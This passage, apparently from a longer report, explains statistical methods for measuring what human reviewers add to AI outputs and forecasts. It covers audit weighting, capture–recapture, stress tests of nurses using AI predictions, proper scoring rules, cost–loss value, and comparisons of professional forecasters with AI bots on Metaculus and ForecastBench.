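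The one error found in the second group accounts for nearly half of that total. If the auditor had found none there, the estimate would have been 20, and with two it would have been 58. The 95% interval runs from 21 to about 120. Even if the second group contains 19 errors, an auditor who draws 500 outputs from it will find none of them about 36% of the time. The estimate would then be 20, although by the rule of three the group could still contain up to about 57 errors.

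For a simple count, this design is hardly more precise than auditing 1,000 outputs at random. The standard error is about 19 errors either way, because the auditor now knows exactly how many errors are in the flagged group but sees a smaller share of the other outputs. The design is much better when the flagged errors cost more than the others. If each flagged error costs $10,000 and every other error costs $100, the standard error of the total loss is about $1,900 with the weighted audit and $134,000 with the random one. But if the one unflagged error would have cost $250,000, it adds $4.75 million to the estimate, and the auditor urgently needs to examine more outputs like it.

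The weights are correct only if every output had some chance of selection and the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who finds 80% of the errors in the outputs they examine will report 39 errors when the true total is about 49. The shortfall could be larger because auditors are also subject to the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more errors when errors are rare. In the example, errors turned up in 4% of the flagged outputs and 0.2% of the others, so the auditor is most likely to overlook an error among the unflagged outputs, where each one counts 19 times. Mixing the two groups without telling the auditor which outputs were flagged should help.

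The audit also gives a detection rate if the organisation knows how many errors the reviewer caught. With 117 catches and 39 misses, the reviewer found 75% of the errors. Across the interval for the misses, the detection rate ranges from about 49% to 85%, which is wide for an audit of 1,000 outputs.

### Comparing two reviewers

*Capture–recapture* estimates how many errors nobody found. Ecologists developed it to count animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, then see what share of a second catch is marked. With AI outputs, two reviewers independently check the same set, and the evaluator counts the errors each finds and the errors both find.

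For example, reviewer A finds 30 errors, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 of these are the same errors. B found 18 of A's 30 errors, or 60%. If B also finds 60% of all errors, B's 24 errors are 60% of the total, which is therefore 40:

estimated total = errors found by A × errors found by B / errors found by both = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about four remain. A found 18 of the 24 errors that B found, so A's estimated detection rate is 75%.

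The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find an error that A found than one that A missed. This assumption fails if both reviewers have the same blind spot. If the outputs contain another 20 errors that neither reviewer can recognise, the true total is 60, but the counts are still 30, 24 and 18, so the estimate is still 40.

The estimate can be too low even when each reviewer has some chance of finding every error. For example, suppose there are 50 errors of common kinds and 50 of very rare kinds, and two reviewers who never influence each other. At the detection rates from Airport Scanner, each reviewer has a 92% chance of finding any given common error and a 27% chance of finding any given rare one.

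| | Common kinds | Rare kinds | All errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each reviewer | 46 | 13.5 | 59.5 |
| Found by both | 42.3 | 3.6 | 46 |
| Found by at least one | 49.7 | 23.4 | 73 |
| Estimate from the pooled counts | | | 77 |

The pooled estimate is that four errors remain, but the actual number is 27, nearly all of rare kinds. A separate estimate for each kind would correct this, but only if the evaluator knows the kinds and both reviewers find some of the same errors in each. That overlap is unlikely for severe errors when the whole record contains only one or two.

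The estimated total will be too high if one reviewer concentrates on numbers and the other on wording, because they will find few of the same errors. To make shared blind spots less likely, an organisation can choose reviewers with different training and give them different information. It can also plant errors of a kind that neither has ever reported. If both miss them, the organisation should not trust a low estimate of what remains.

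### Testing reviewers when the AI system fails badly

In a *stress test*, the evaluator runs the AI system on past cases with known outcomes and selects some where it was right, some where it was mediocre and some where it was badly wrong. People then judge these cases with and without the system's output, and the evaluator reports the results separately for each level of AI performance.

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses this way. Their study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, and they describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient on a scale up to 10. Participants worked in four conditions: without AI, with a predicted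 probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations highlighting relevant data, and with both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages express the change in concern as a share of the gap that unaided participants put between emergencies and other patients. A fall of 100% therefore means that concern moved in the wrong direction by the full size of that gap.

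An overall average could easily hide this. Suppose nine in ten predictions are as good as the best ones in the study and the tenth is as misleading as the worst. At the midpoints of those two ranges, average performance would be about 43% better than without AI, and it would stay better until more than a third of the predictions were that misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average would adopt the tool without learning that nurses using it could mistake an emergency for a stable patient.

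The study compares people with AI to people without it, so it doesn't directly measure what the nurses add to the algorithm. But it shows that reviewers can fail to help in "broken leg" cases, where they should be most useful. The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily by themselves, yet participants who saw its misleading predictions consistently misjudged those patients. Their accuracy without AI would therefore greatly overstate how many of the algorithm's errors they would catch. Annotations did not prevent these misjudgments, and Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had.

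Most participants were students, although the analysis accounted for clinical experience. The study used only ten patient cases, so the results for the most misleading predictions depend on very few patients. The effect might be much larger or smaller in another hospital or with another display.

Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) reports that the study's researchers recommend, at a minimum, evaluating people and AI together and testing them on both strong and weak AI performance. This is good advice for finding weaknesses, but the average result of a stress test doesn't estimate everyday performance, because the evaluator chooses how many failures the test contains. To estimate everyday performance, the evaluator has to weight each result by how often such cases occur in real work. The test also leaves out failures that nobody has seen or imagined yet.

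### From a test result to real work

The detection rate from a test is one of three numbers that determine what a reviewer's catches are worth:

value of catches per output = rate of real errors × detection rate at real prevalence × severity

If a $250,000 error occurs in one of every 10,000 outputs and the reviewer catches 60% of them, those catches are worth an average of $15 per output. Using a 90% detection rate from a test with many errors would give $22.50.

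The calculation should be done separately for each kind of error. Suppose that 10,000 outputs contain 100 ordinary errors costing $100 each, of which the reviewer catches 90%, and one $250,000 error, which the reviewer has a 30% chance of catching. On average, the reviewer's catches are worth $8.40 per output. Multiplying the overall error rate by the average detection rate (89%) and the average severity ($2,574) instead gives about $23, because the average detection rate is based almost entirely on the $100 errors.

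All three numbers are uncertain, and the uncertainties multiply. In the $15 example, the error rate might be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the detection rate by a factor of 1.5 and the severity by a factor of 2.5. If these uncertainties are independent, we can combine them by adding the squares of their logarithms:

combined factor = exp √((ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 2.5)²) ≈ 4.4

The value of review could then plausibly be anywhere from $3.40 to $66 per output, a factor of about 4.4 either side of $15. If review costs $5, it might not pay for itself. Measuring the detection rate perfectly would reduce the factor only to 4.2. Knowing the error rate exactly would reduce it to 2.7, which would put the whole range above $5. An organisation in this position should spend its next research budget on measuring how often large errors happen rather than on another seeded test.

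The estimate must also subtract losses from harmful overrides. If the reviewer turns one in 25,000 correct outputs into a $250,000 loss, that costs $10 per output and reduces the $15 benefit from catching errors to $5, just enough to pay for the review. A seeded test would almost never detect harmful overrides this rare.

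## How should forecasts be scored when a few questions matter most?

When a reviewer edits an AI system's forecasts, an evaluator can score both versions against the same outcomes, but the size of the gain depends on the scoring method. Raising the forecast chance of a disaster from 1% to 5% can look negligible under one method and large under another that measures money saved.

### Proper scoring rules

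A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a worse expected score.

Some natural-looking scoring rules are improper. Suppose an evaluator scores forecasts by their absolute difference from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance expects a difference of 0.095 by saying 5%, but only 0.05 by saying 0%. People scored this way would learn to ignore rare risks.

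The two most common rules for yes-or-no events are both strictly proper. If p is the forecast and y is the outcome,

Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Lower is better for the Brier score, and higher is better for the log score.

Suppose the AI system's forecast is 1%, the human's is 5%, and the true chance is 5%. The table shows the human's gain over the AI system on each score. The last row is for a decision-maker who can avert a loss L by spending 2% of L and does so only when the forecast is above 2%.

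| Measure | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Expected gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brier score | +0.0776 | −0.0024 | +0.0016 |
| Log score | +1.609 | −0.041 | +0.041 |
| Money | +98% of L | −2% of L | +3% of L |

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and a human forecasts 5% while an AI system forecasts 1%. The human's forecast is exactly right, and its expected Brier score is better by 0.05 × 0.0776 − 0.95 × 0.0024 = 0.0016. But the AI system scores better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is on 95% of such questions. An evaluator who counted how often each forecaster did better would therefore prefer the AI system by 19 to 1.

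When the human's forecast equals the true probability, the expected improvement in Brier score is the square of the gap between the human's forecast and the AI system's. Correcting a forecast from 1% to 5% therefore improves the expected score as much as correcting one from 46% to 50%. If the true probability is 5%, correcting the AI system's underestimate can improve the expected score by at most 0.0025.

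The log score is much more sensitive at low probabilities. Moving from 1% to 5% raises the expected score by 0.041, while moving from 46% to 50% raises it by only 0.003. If the AI system had forecast 0.01%, the human's expected gain would be 0.26. If it had forecast 0% and the event had happened, its score would have been minus infinity. A single forecast of 0% can therefore decide a whole comparison, so an evaluator who uses the log score should set a minimum allowed probability in advance.

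### The cost–loss model

The money row comes from the *cost–loss model*, which meteorologists have used since the 1950s. A decision-maker can pay C to protect against an event, or pay nothing and lose L if it happens. Going unprotected against an event with probability p costs pL on average, so protection is worth buying when p is greater than C/L. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2015), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, point out that a small improvement in a forecast's score can therefore be worth a lot, while a large improvement can be worth nothing.

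The next table shows what the human's 5% is worth to four decision-makers.

| Cost of protection | Acting on the AI system's 1% | Acting on the human's 5% | Expected gain |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 0.5% of L | protects | protects | 0 |
| 2% of L | does not protect | protects | 3% of L |
| 4% of L | does not protect | protects | 1% of L |
| 10% of L | does not protect | does not protect | 0 |

If L is $1 million, the second decision-maker gains $30,000 per question from the edit, while the first and last gain nothing. The edit matters only to decision-makers whose cost–loss ratio is between 1% and 5%.

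The Brier gain looks so small because the Brier score gives equal weight to all cost–loss ratios from 0 to 100%, and the edit changes decisions at only 4% of them. If decision-makers are spread evenly over these ratios, their average gain is 0.08% of L, exactly half the Brier gain of 0.0016. The same factor of one half holds for any pair of forecasts. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues trace the link between the Brier score and decision value to work by Murphy in 1969. The log score is also an average over decision-makers, but it gives a cost–loss ratio of 2% about 13 times as much weight as a ratio of 50%.

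The reverse can also happen. Suppose the true chance is 50%, the AI system forecasts 30% and the human changes the forecast to 50%. The Brier gain is 0.04, which is 25 times as large as before. But a decision-maker with a ratio of 2% would have taken protective action at 30% anyway, so the edit is worth nothing to them.

An evaluator who doesn't know who will use a forecast can report its value at several cost–loss ratios. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, does this using *relative economic value*, which is the saving as a share of what perfect foresight would save. With the AI system's forecast as the baseline and a cost–loss ratio of 2%, perfect foresight would save 4.9% of L per question, so the human's saving of 3% of L is about 61% of the maximum.

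The same arithmetic applies to harmful overrides. If the AI system correctly forecasts 5% and the human lowers it to 1%, the second decision-maker loses 3% of L per question. If the true chance is 1% and the human raises the forecast to 5%, the decision-maker loses a net 1% of L on unnecessary protection.

The 3% gain also depends on the decision-maker acting on the forecast and on protection working completely. The gain falls to 0.5% of L if protection prevents only half the loss, and to zero if the decision-maker ignores every warning below 10%.

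### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to judge forecasts after something terrible has happened. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use this case to introduce the general problem that the best strategy is to predict disaster every time if evaluators score only the occasions when disaster struck.

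Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each about an event with a 5% chance of happening, and 50 of the events happen. An alarmist forecasts 95% for every one.

| Forecast on every question | Brier score, the 50 events only | Brier score, all 1,000 questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI system, 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0491 |
| Human, 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| Alarmist, 95% | 0.0025 | 0.8575 |

The alarmist's score is almost perfect on the 50 events but about 18 times as bad as the human's across all the questions. A decision-maker whose protection costs 2% of L would protect under either forecast, so the difference wouldn't affect them. One whose protection costs 50% of L would waste 45% of L per question by following the alarmist.

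Lerch and colleagues show the same effect for forecasts of a quantity. They simulated outcomes that were partly predictable and compared a forecaster who knew the predictable part with an "extremist" who also knew it but always added 2.5 to the forecast. The extremist's mean squared error was much higher over all outcomes (6.96 versus 0.67) but lower on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 versus 2.12), so scoring only those outcomes made the extremist look like the better forecaster. This reversal disappears when events are highly predictable, but disasters often are not.

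Giving extra weight to disasters, instead of dropping the other questions, has a milder version of the same flaw. If an evaluator multiplies the score by w whenever the event happens, a forecaster who believes the chance is q does best by reporting

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With a weight of 10, someone who believes 5% should say 34%. With a weight of 100, they should say 84%.

This kind of selection can mislead even when nobody exaggerates. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which everyone asks whether the shortage was forecast. Even a good forecast will look too low if it is judged only on such days, because demand was unusually high on them.

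Selecting by outcome can change which model looks best in real data too. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A flexible model did better than a simple one over all quarters, but the simple model looked better on the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth or the highest inflation. All four models even appeared to predict inflation more accurately a year ahead than in the current quarter.

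An inquiry that examines only disasters will favour a reviewer who always raises the forecast probability of disaster, even one who knows nothing. It will also miss every false alarm, which is where such a reviewer does harm.

### Valid ways to emphasise important questions

The earlier rule that subgroups be defined only by what people knew beforehand also applies here. An evaluator could score every question on which the AI system's forecast was below 2% and the possible loss was above $1 million, regardless of the outcome. Lerch and colleagues confirm that grouping cases by forecast is sound. Grouping by the AI system's forecast is safer than grouping by the reviewer's, because a reviewer could keep a question out of the scored group by choosing a different number.

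An evaluator can also keep every question and assign *importance weights* in advance. If d is the human's gain on a question and w is its weight,

weighted gain = Σwd / Σw

Suppose the human worsens the average Brier score by 0.0002 on 990 ordinary questions and improves it by 0.0016 on ten questions with 1,000 times as much at stake. The unweighted average is a loss of 0.00018, but weighting by the stakes turns it into a gain of 0.0014. The weights have to depend on the question and not on its outcome, or they create the same incentive to exaggerate as before. Weighting also makes the result much less certain, because the weighted average here is about as noisy as an unweighted average of 12 questions.

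*Threshold-weighted scores* are for forecasts of a quantity, such as temperature, when the high or low values matter most. A complete forecast gives the probability F(z) that the outcome will be z or lower, for every z. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all these yes-or-no questions, and the threshold-weighted version gives some of them more weight:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

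Here y is the outcome, 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome is z or lower and 0 otherwise, and w(z) is the weight. Lower scores are better. For people whose decisions depend on temperatures above 40°C, *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) suggests setting w(z) to 1 above 40 and 0 below. How the forecast distributes probability below 40°C then has no effect on the score. As *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) explains, this weighting is equivalent to moving all the probability below the threshold onto the threshold.

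For example, suppose the AI system and a human give these chances that tomorrow's temperature will exceed each level:

| Range of z | AI system | Human |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40–41°C | 10% | 30% |
| 41–42°C | 4% | 15% |
| 42–43°C | 1% | 5% |

If the temperature reaches 42°C, the AI system scores 0.9² + 0.96² + 0.01² = 1.73 and the human scores 1.22. If it reaches only 38°C, the scores are 0.01 and 0.12. The cool day is still scored, and the human does worse on it for having raised the alarm. If these are the only two possible results, the human has the better expected score when the chance of the hot day is above about one in six. The score remains proper because the weight depends on the threshold z rather than the outcome y.

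The Australian Bureau of Meteorology used a related score to test whether its meteorologists were improving its forecasts. By the mid-2010s, the Bureau had an automated forecast that they could edit. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2016 the meteorologists were unknowingly making temperature forecasts for the Northern Territory worse. Meteorologists across the country later stopped editing most temperature forecasts but continued to edit those for extreme heat, where they believed they were helping.

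Over the summer of 2019–20, ordinary mean squared error showed no benefit from the meteorologists' edits. A threshold-weighted version, which emphasised the hottest 3% of the usual range at each station, showed that the edits improved short-range forecasts by about as much as shortening the lead time by one day. The improvement was statistically significant for forecasts one to three days ahead. Although the result covers only one exceptional summer, it is good evidence that an average can miss a real human contribution, because the meteorologists had claimed the benefit before the Bureau developed a fair way to test it.

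### What weighted scores can't settle

A proper weighted score can still reflect the wrong priorities. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a European physics-based weather model with three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of the heat records it predicted never happened. Aurora, one of the AI models, missed 73%, but only 29% of the heat records it predicted were false alarms. The physics-based model generally did best when only the records that occurred were scored, but the AI models did better at longer range on threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms.

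But that score penalises false alarms heavily. With a threshold of 40°C, the penalty is 3 points for forecasting 41°C on a day that reaches 39°C, but only 1 point for forecasting 39°C on a day that reaches 41°C. A city that fears an unexpected heatwave more than an unnecessary warning would want the miss to be penalised more. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) sets out that, in the cost–loss model, a miss costs L − C more than a perfect forecast and a false alarm costs C more. When C is 2% of L, a miss is therefore 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

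Biegert and colleagues also found that the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in how often they predicted them. Statistical recalibration can correct that kind of bias. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrates every model before applying a threshold-weighted score. Evaluators of human review should try recalibrating the forecasts from before and after review in the same way. If a reviewer only raises every 1% forecast to 5%, a simple formula could do the same for less money.

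Weighting also doesn't make up for the shortage of rare events. By the sample-size formula used earlier, an evaluator would need about 930 questions like the one in the first example to detect the human's gain in Brier score, 600 for the log score and 410 for money at a 2% ratio. In a set of 20 such questions, there is a 36% chance that the event never happens, in which case the AI system's forecast of 1% does better than the human's correct forecast of 5% on all three measures.

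Threshold-weighted scores have the same weakness. Lerch and colleagues note that when no outcome exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gives extremes the lowest probability scores best. In their simulations, weighted scores did not consistently detect the better forecast more often than ordinary scores did, and the ordinary log score sometimes did much better.

### A test on lopsided football games

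Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, tested the idea that averages hide an advantage at the extremes. They compared betting markets, which combine many people's judgements, with polls and simple models on thousands of American football games. The crudest model gave the home team a 58% chance in every game. A *win–loss model* adjusted this for the two teams' records:

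chance that home team A beats team B = 0.58 + (R_A − R_B) / 2

where R is the share of its last 16 games that a team won. In predicting the final points difference, the markets had a typical error of 13.3 points. The win–loss model was only 0.4 points worse, and the crudest model's error was 14.5.

Most professional football games are between well-matched teams, so a forecaster can do poorly on one-sided games with little effect on its average score. To address this objection, Goel and colleagues repeated the comparison on games between a team that had won at least nine of its last 16 and one that had lost at least nine. These games made up 37% of the data. Selecting them was valid because the selection used only past records.

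| Method | Typical error in lopsided games, points |
|---|---:|
| TradeSports market | 13.0 |
| Las Vegas market | 13.2 |
| Average of entrants in a forecasting contest | 13.4 |
| Win–loss model | 13.5 |
| Crudest model | 15.1 |

The overall average had hidden some of the crudest model's weakness, but the markets' advantage over the win–loss model was still only 0.3 to 0.5 points.

This is a fair test of one-sided games but a weak test of rare events. When a team with nine wins in 16 games plays one with seven, the win–loss model gives the home team about a 64% chance of winning if it is the stronger side and 52% if it is the weaker, so a win by either team would not be very surprising. Goel and colleagues also argue that differences of a few percentage points are unlikely to matter in business or policy, partly because a forecast is only one input to a decision. In the cost–loss model, such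 a difference matters only if it changes what someone does.

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander objects that sport is a bad place to look for forecasting skill because its organisers work hard to make it unpredictable. Salary caps and player drafts keep teams evenly matched, so even a big improvement in forecasting looks small. He notes that the markets' lead over the win–loss model was half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. In football, the markets' Brier score is 0.04 better than the score from always guessing 50%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where many questions are about geopolitics, professional forecasters beat the same guess by 0.13.

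Alexander is right that the football results may not apply to more predictable subjects. But the 0.13 doesn't show that people would add more on those subjects, because always forecasting 50% is a much weaker baseline than the win–loss model. In his example of whether the United States will bomb Canada in the next month, a simple model based on how often such things happen would also give a probability of 1% or less. To find out what people add on rare questions, an evaluator would have to compare them with that kind of model.

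## What do forecasting records show about what people add to models?

Some sales and weather forecasters keep both a model's forecast and a person's revision of it. Comparing both with the outcome shows what the revision added. In the better-known contests between people and AI systems, people make their own forecasts instead of revising a model's.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI forecasting systems (bots) answer questions about future events, and ten professional forecasters answer a sample of the same questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the professionals beat a team of ten top bots by an average of 1.25 points per question over 99 questions. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points.

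For a yes-or-no question, the score is

professionals' lead = 100 × ln(professionals' probability / bots' probability)

where both probabilities are those given to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 72% and the bots 60%, the professionals lead by 18 points. A lead of 1.25 points is like giving it 60.8% instead of 60%.

The 95% interval for the average lead runs from −2.37 to 4.87, so the bots may have been slightly better. The lead also varies widely from question to question. Half the interval's width is 3.62 points, or 1.98 standard errors, so the standard error is 1.83. Multiplying by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points, more than 14 times the average lead. By the sample-size formula used earlier, confirming a lead of 1.25 points would take roughly 1,650 questions. At 99 questions a tournament and three tournaments a year, that would take more than five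 years, and the bots would have changed many times by then. The 2025 lead was large enough that about 35 questions would have confirmed it.

The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions. Counting each question as a win for one side, as McNemar's test does, gives a z of about 2.7, which would be unlikely if the two teams were equally likely to win each question. But the professionals didn't clearly score higher, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The rare large gains in this tournament tended to go to the bots. People who defend human oversight usually describe the opposite pattern, with the machine slightly better on most days and the person much better on a few.

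One possible explanation is that the professionals were more confident. Suppose they give an event a 3% chance and the bots give it 7%. The professionals outscore the bots by 4 points when the event doesn't happen and trail by 85 when it does. If the true chance is 5%, the professionals do better on 19 out of 20 such questions but score slightly lower on average. The published averages don't show whether this happened. They also count every question equally, so they don't show whether the bots' big wins came on questions that mattered.

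They also don't show how concentrated the professionals' lead was. The lead totals about 124 points over 99 questions, and a single question would account for all of it if the professionals gave the actual outcome 90% and the bots gave it 26%.

The tournament leaves out some of the errors a human reviewer would find easiest to catch. Metaculus's software rejects numeric forecasts that put little or no probability inside the range the question allows, so bots aren't penalized for their worst ones. The bot team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts, which removes most single blunders. The maker of nostreambot, one of the ten bots, has described a mistake over units that lost the bot 80 points on one question, or an average of 0.8 points per question over 99 questions. A person who glanced at that forecast might well have noticed the mistake, but so might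 a simple automatic check, which would reduce what the person adds.

The more basic limitation is that nobody in the tournament edited a bot's forecast, and the professionals and the bots could not see each other's answers. The tournament therefore measured which side forecasts better alone, not what a person would add to a bot.

The same data do allow a rough estimate of what the professionals could have added. Suppose someone had averaged the two teams' probabilities, p and q, on every question. Because of the shape of the logarithm,

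ln((p + q) / 2) ≥ (ln p + ln q) / 2

so the average forecast always scores at least as well as the midpoint of the two scores. The professionals led by 1.25 points, so the blend would have beaten the bots alone by at least 0.6 points per question in this sample. That is a real increment, though a small one for the work of ten professionals who had three days for each question. It is also as uncertain as the lead it comes from.

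The next tournament was even closer, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points and a p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is consistent with either side being ahead by 6 points. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, compared with nine in spring.

In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone, for the first time, and other AI systems took second and fifth place, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Each cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so the winner's score depends a good deal on luck. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had judged the best people and the best bots too close to tell apart, and the later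 results don't settle which are better. None of these contests has tested whether the value of human review of AI forecasts comes from rare cases.

### What forecasters add to a market price

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closer to measuring what a forecaster adds to an existing forecast. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On these questions, forecasters see the market's price, which works as a probability, before they answer, and they can copy it or change it. The benchmark uses the market as the baseline by subtracting its Brier score from the forecaster's on the same question.

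Most of the public argument has been about whether AI systems have caught up with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of GPT-4.5, the best model tested. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system in that report, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 against the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

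A high p-value means the test did not detect a difference between the two, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the intervals overlap substantially. It also warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison on this point. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but several of its objections are sound. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although research has found that teams forecast better. Some of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are easy to look up in sports data. And GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994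 with the market prices it had seen, so a good score on market questions may depend heavily on those prices.

Good Judgment's own evidence for human value is weaker. It reports that the Financial Times tested an AI system on US Federal Reserve decisions and found it no better than the market. It also reports that superforecasters held at 100% for a rate cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. But compared with a market forecast of 92%, a forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.006 when it is right and worsens it by 0.154 when it is wrong. Forecasting 100% therefore improves the average score only if the forecaster is right more than 96% of the time, and one correct call can't establish that. Good Judgment's other example, the superforecasters' calm after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, is also a success chosen after the event.

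A pseudonymous forum post goes back to the more useful question of whether anyone improves on the market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions and tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems. Two came out ahead of the market with some statistical support:

| Forecaster | Improvement in Brier score over the market | 95% interval | p-value |
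|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 | 0.017 |
| Cassi's system | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 | 0.004 |

In 527 tests, a few forecasters will look good by luck, so Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among results declared significant. After the correction, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. About 90 had no clear disadvantage. If all 90 were as good as the market, about two would be significantly ahead by chance on an uncorrected test, and Dominus found two such forecasters.

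Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system should count without the correction because other people had singled them out weeks before. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start. It doesn't work for Cassi's system, which the institute named in July because it topped a leaderboard that used many of the same questions. The correction is meant to prevent the mistake of choosing the best of several hundred entries and then testing it on the data used to choose it.

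The tests also use the wrong price for the question Dominus asks. Forecasters saw a price from ten days before their forecasts were due, but the benchmark compares their forecasts with the price on the due date, which they had not seen. The later price had a Brier score 0.0076 better. Someone who copied the earlier price would therefore look slightly worse than the market, and some of the 442 may have improved on the price they saw. If the same gap applies to the superforecasters' questions, their improvement over the earlier price was nearer 0.025. Dominus estimates that 69 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored better than copying would have, though this count is not adjusted for luck.

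Dominus accurately quotes the p-values and caveats in the institute's post. Dominus calculated the comparison with the market from the institute's public data, and the post links to the code. The two sets of results are compatible, because an AI system can be as good as the superforecasters while the evidence that either improves on the market is still weak.

ForecastBench also tests what its reference models do with a good baseline by running them on the same questions with and without the market price. On an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, Dominus puts them at 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Seeing the price helped the models a great deal, but they lost some of the gain by changing it. Here models made the changes, but a person's override can do the same kind of harm.

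Dominus finds that the average forecaster's edge over the market is largest where the price is closest to 50%. This pattern need not reflect skill on hard questions, because a forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 50% would also produce it. That forecaster would match the market when its price is 50% and score about 0.23 worse per question when a well-calibrated market's price is 2%. Most of the 527 forecasters did worse than the market, so the larger "edge" near 50% is partly a smaller deficit. The edge differed by 0.013 between the most and least favourable price ranges for the 90 strongest forecasters, compared with 0.035 for all forecasters.

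This finding is also weak evidence that people add no value on rare events. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If those prices were right on average, even someone who knew every answer could improve the score on those questions by less than 0.05 per question. As the cost–loss model showed, a gain that small can still be worth a lot of money.

By a rough estimate, one question could have supplied about half of the superforecasters' total gain, but hardly all of it. They answered 57 market questions that have since resolved, with an average gain of 0.0173, which adds up to about 0.99. The interval in the table implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question, and a single gain much above 0.5 would have made it larger. The underlying data are public, so plotting the actual concentration curve would take little work. The same figures imply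 that confirming an advantage of this size would take about 110 questions, roughly twice as many as the superforecasters answered. The institute planned a new round for autumn 2026.

People may still have more to add on questions that the benchmarks don't include. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander reports that experts he spoke to thought AI systems remained worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Testing this opinion would require scoring both on the same conditional questions.

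### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Companies that forecast their sales have long had an arrangement that the contests lack, in which software produces a forecast, a planner changes it or leaves it alone, and the company learns a few weeks later how much it sold.

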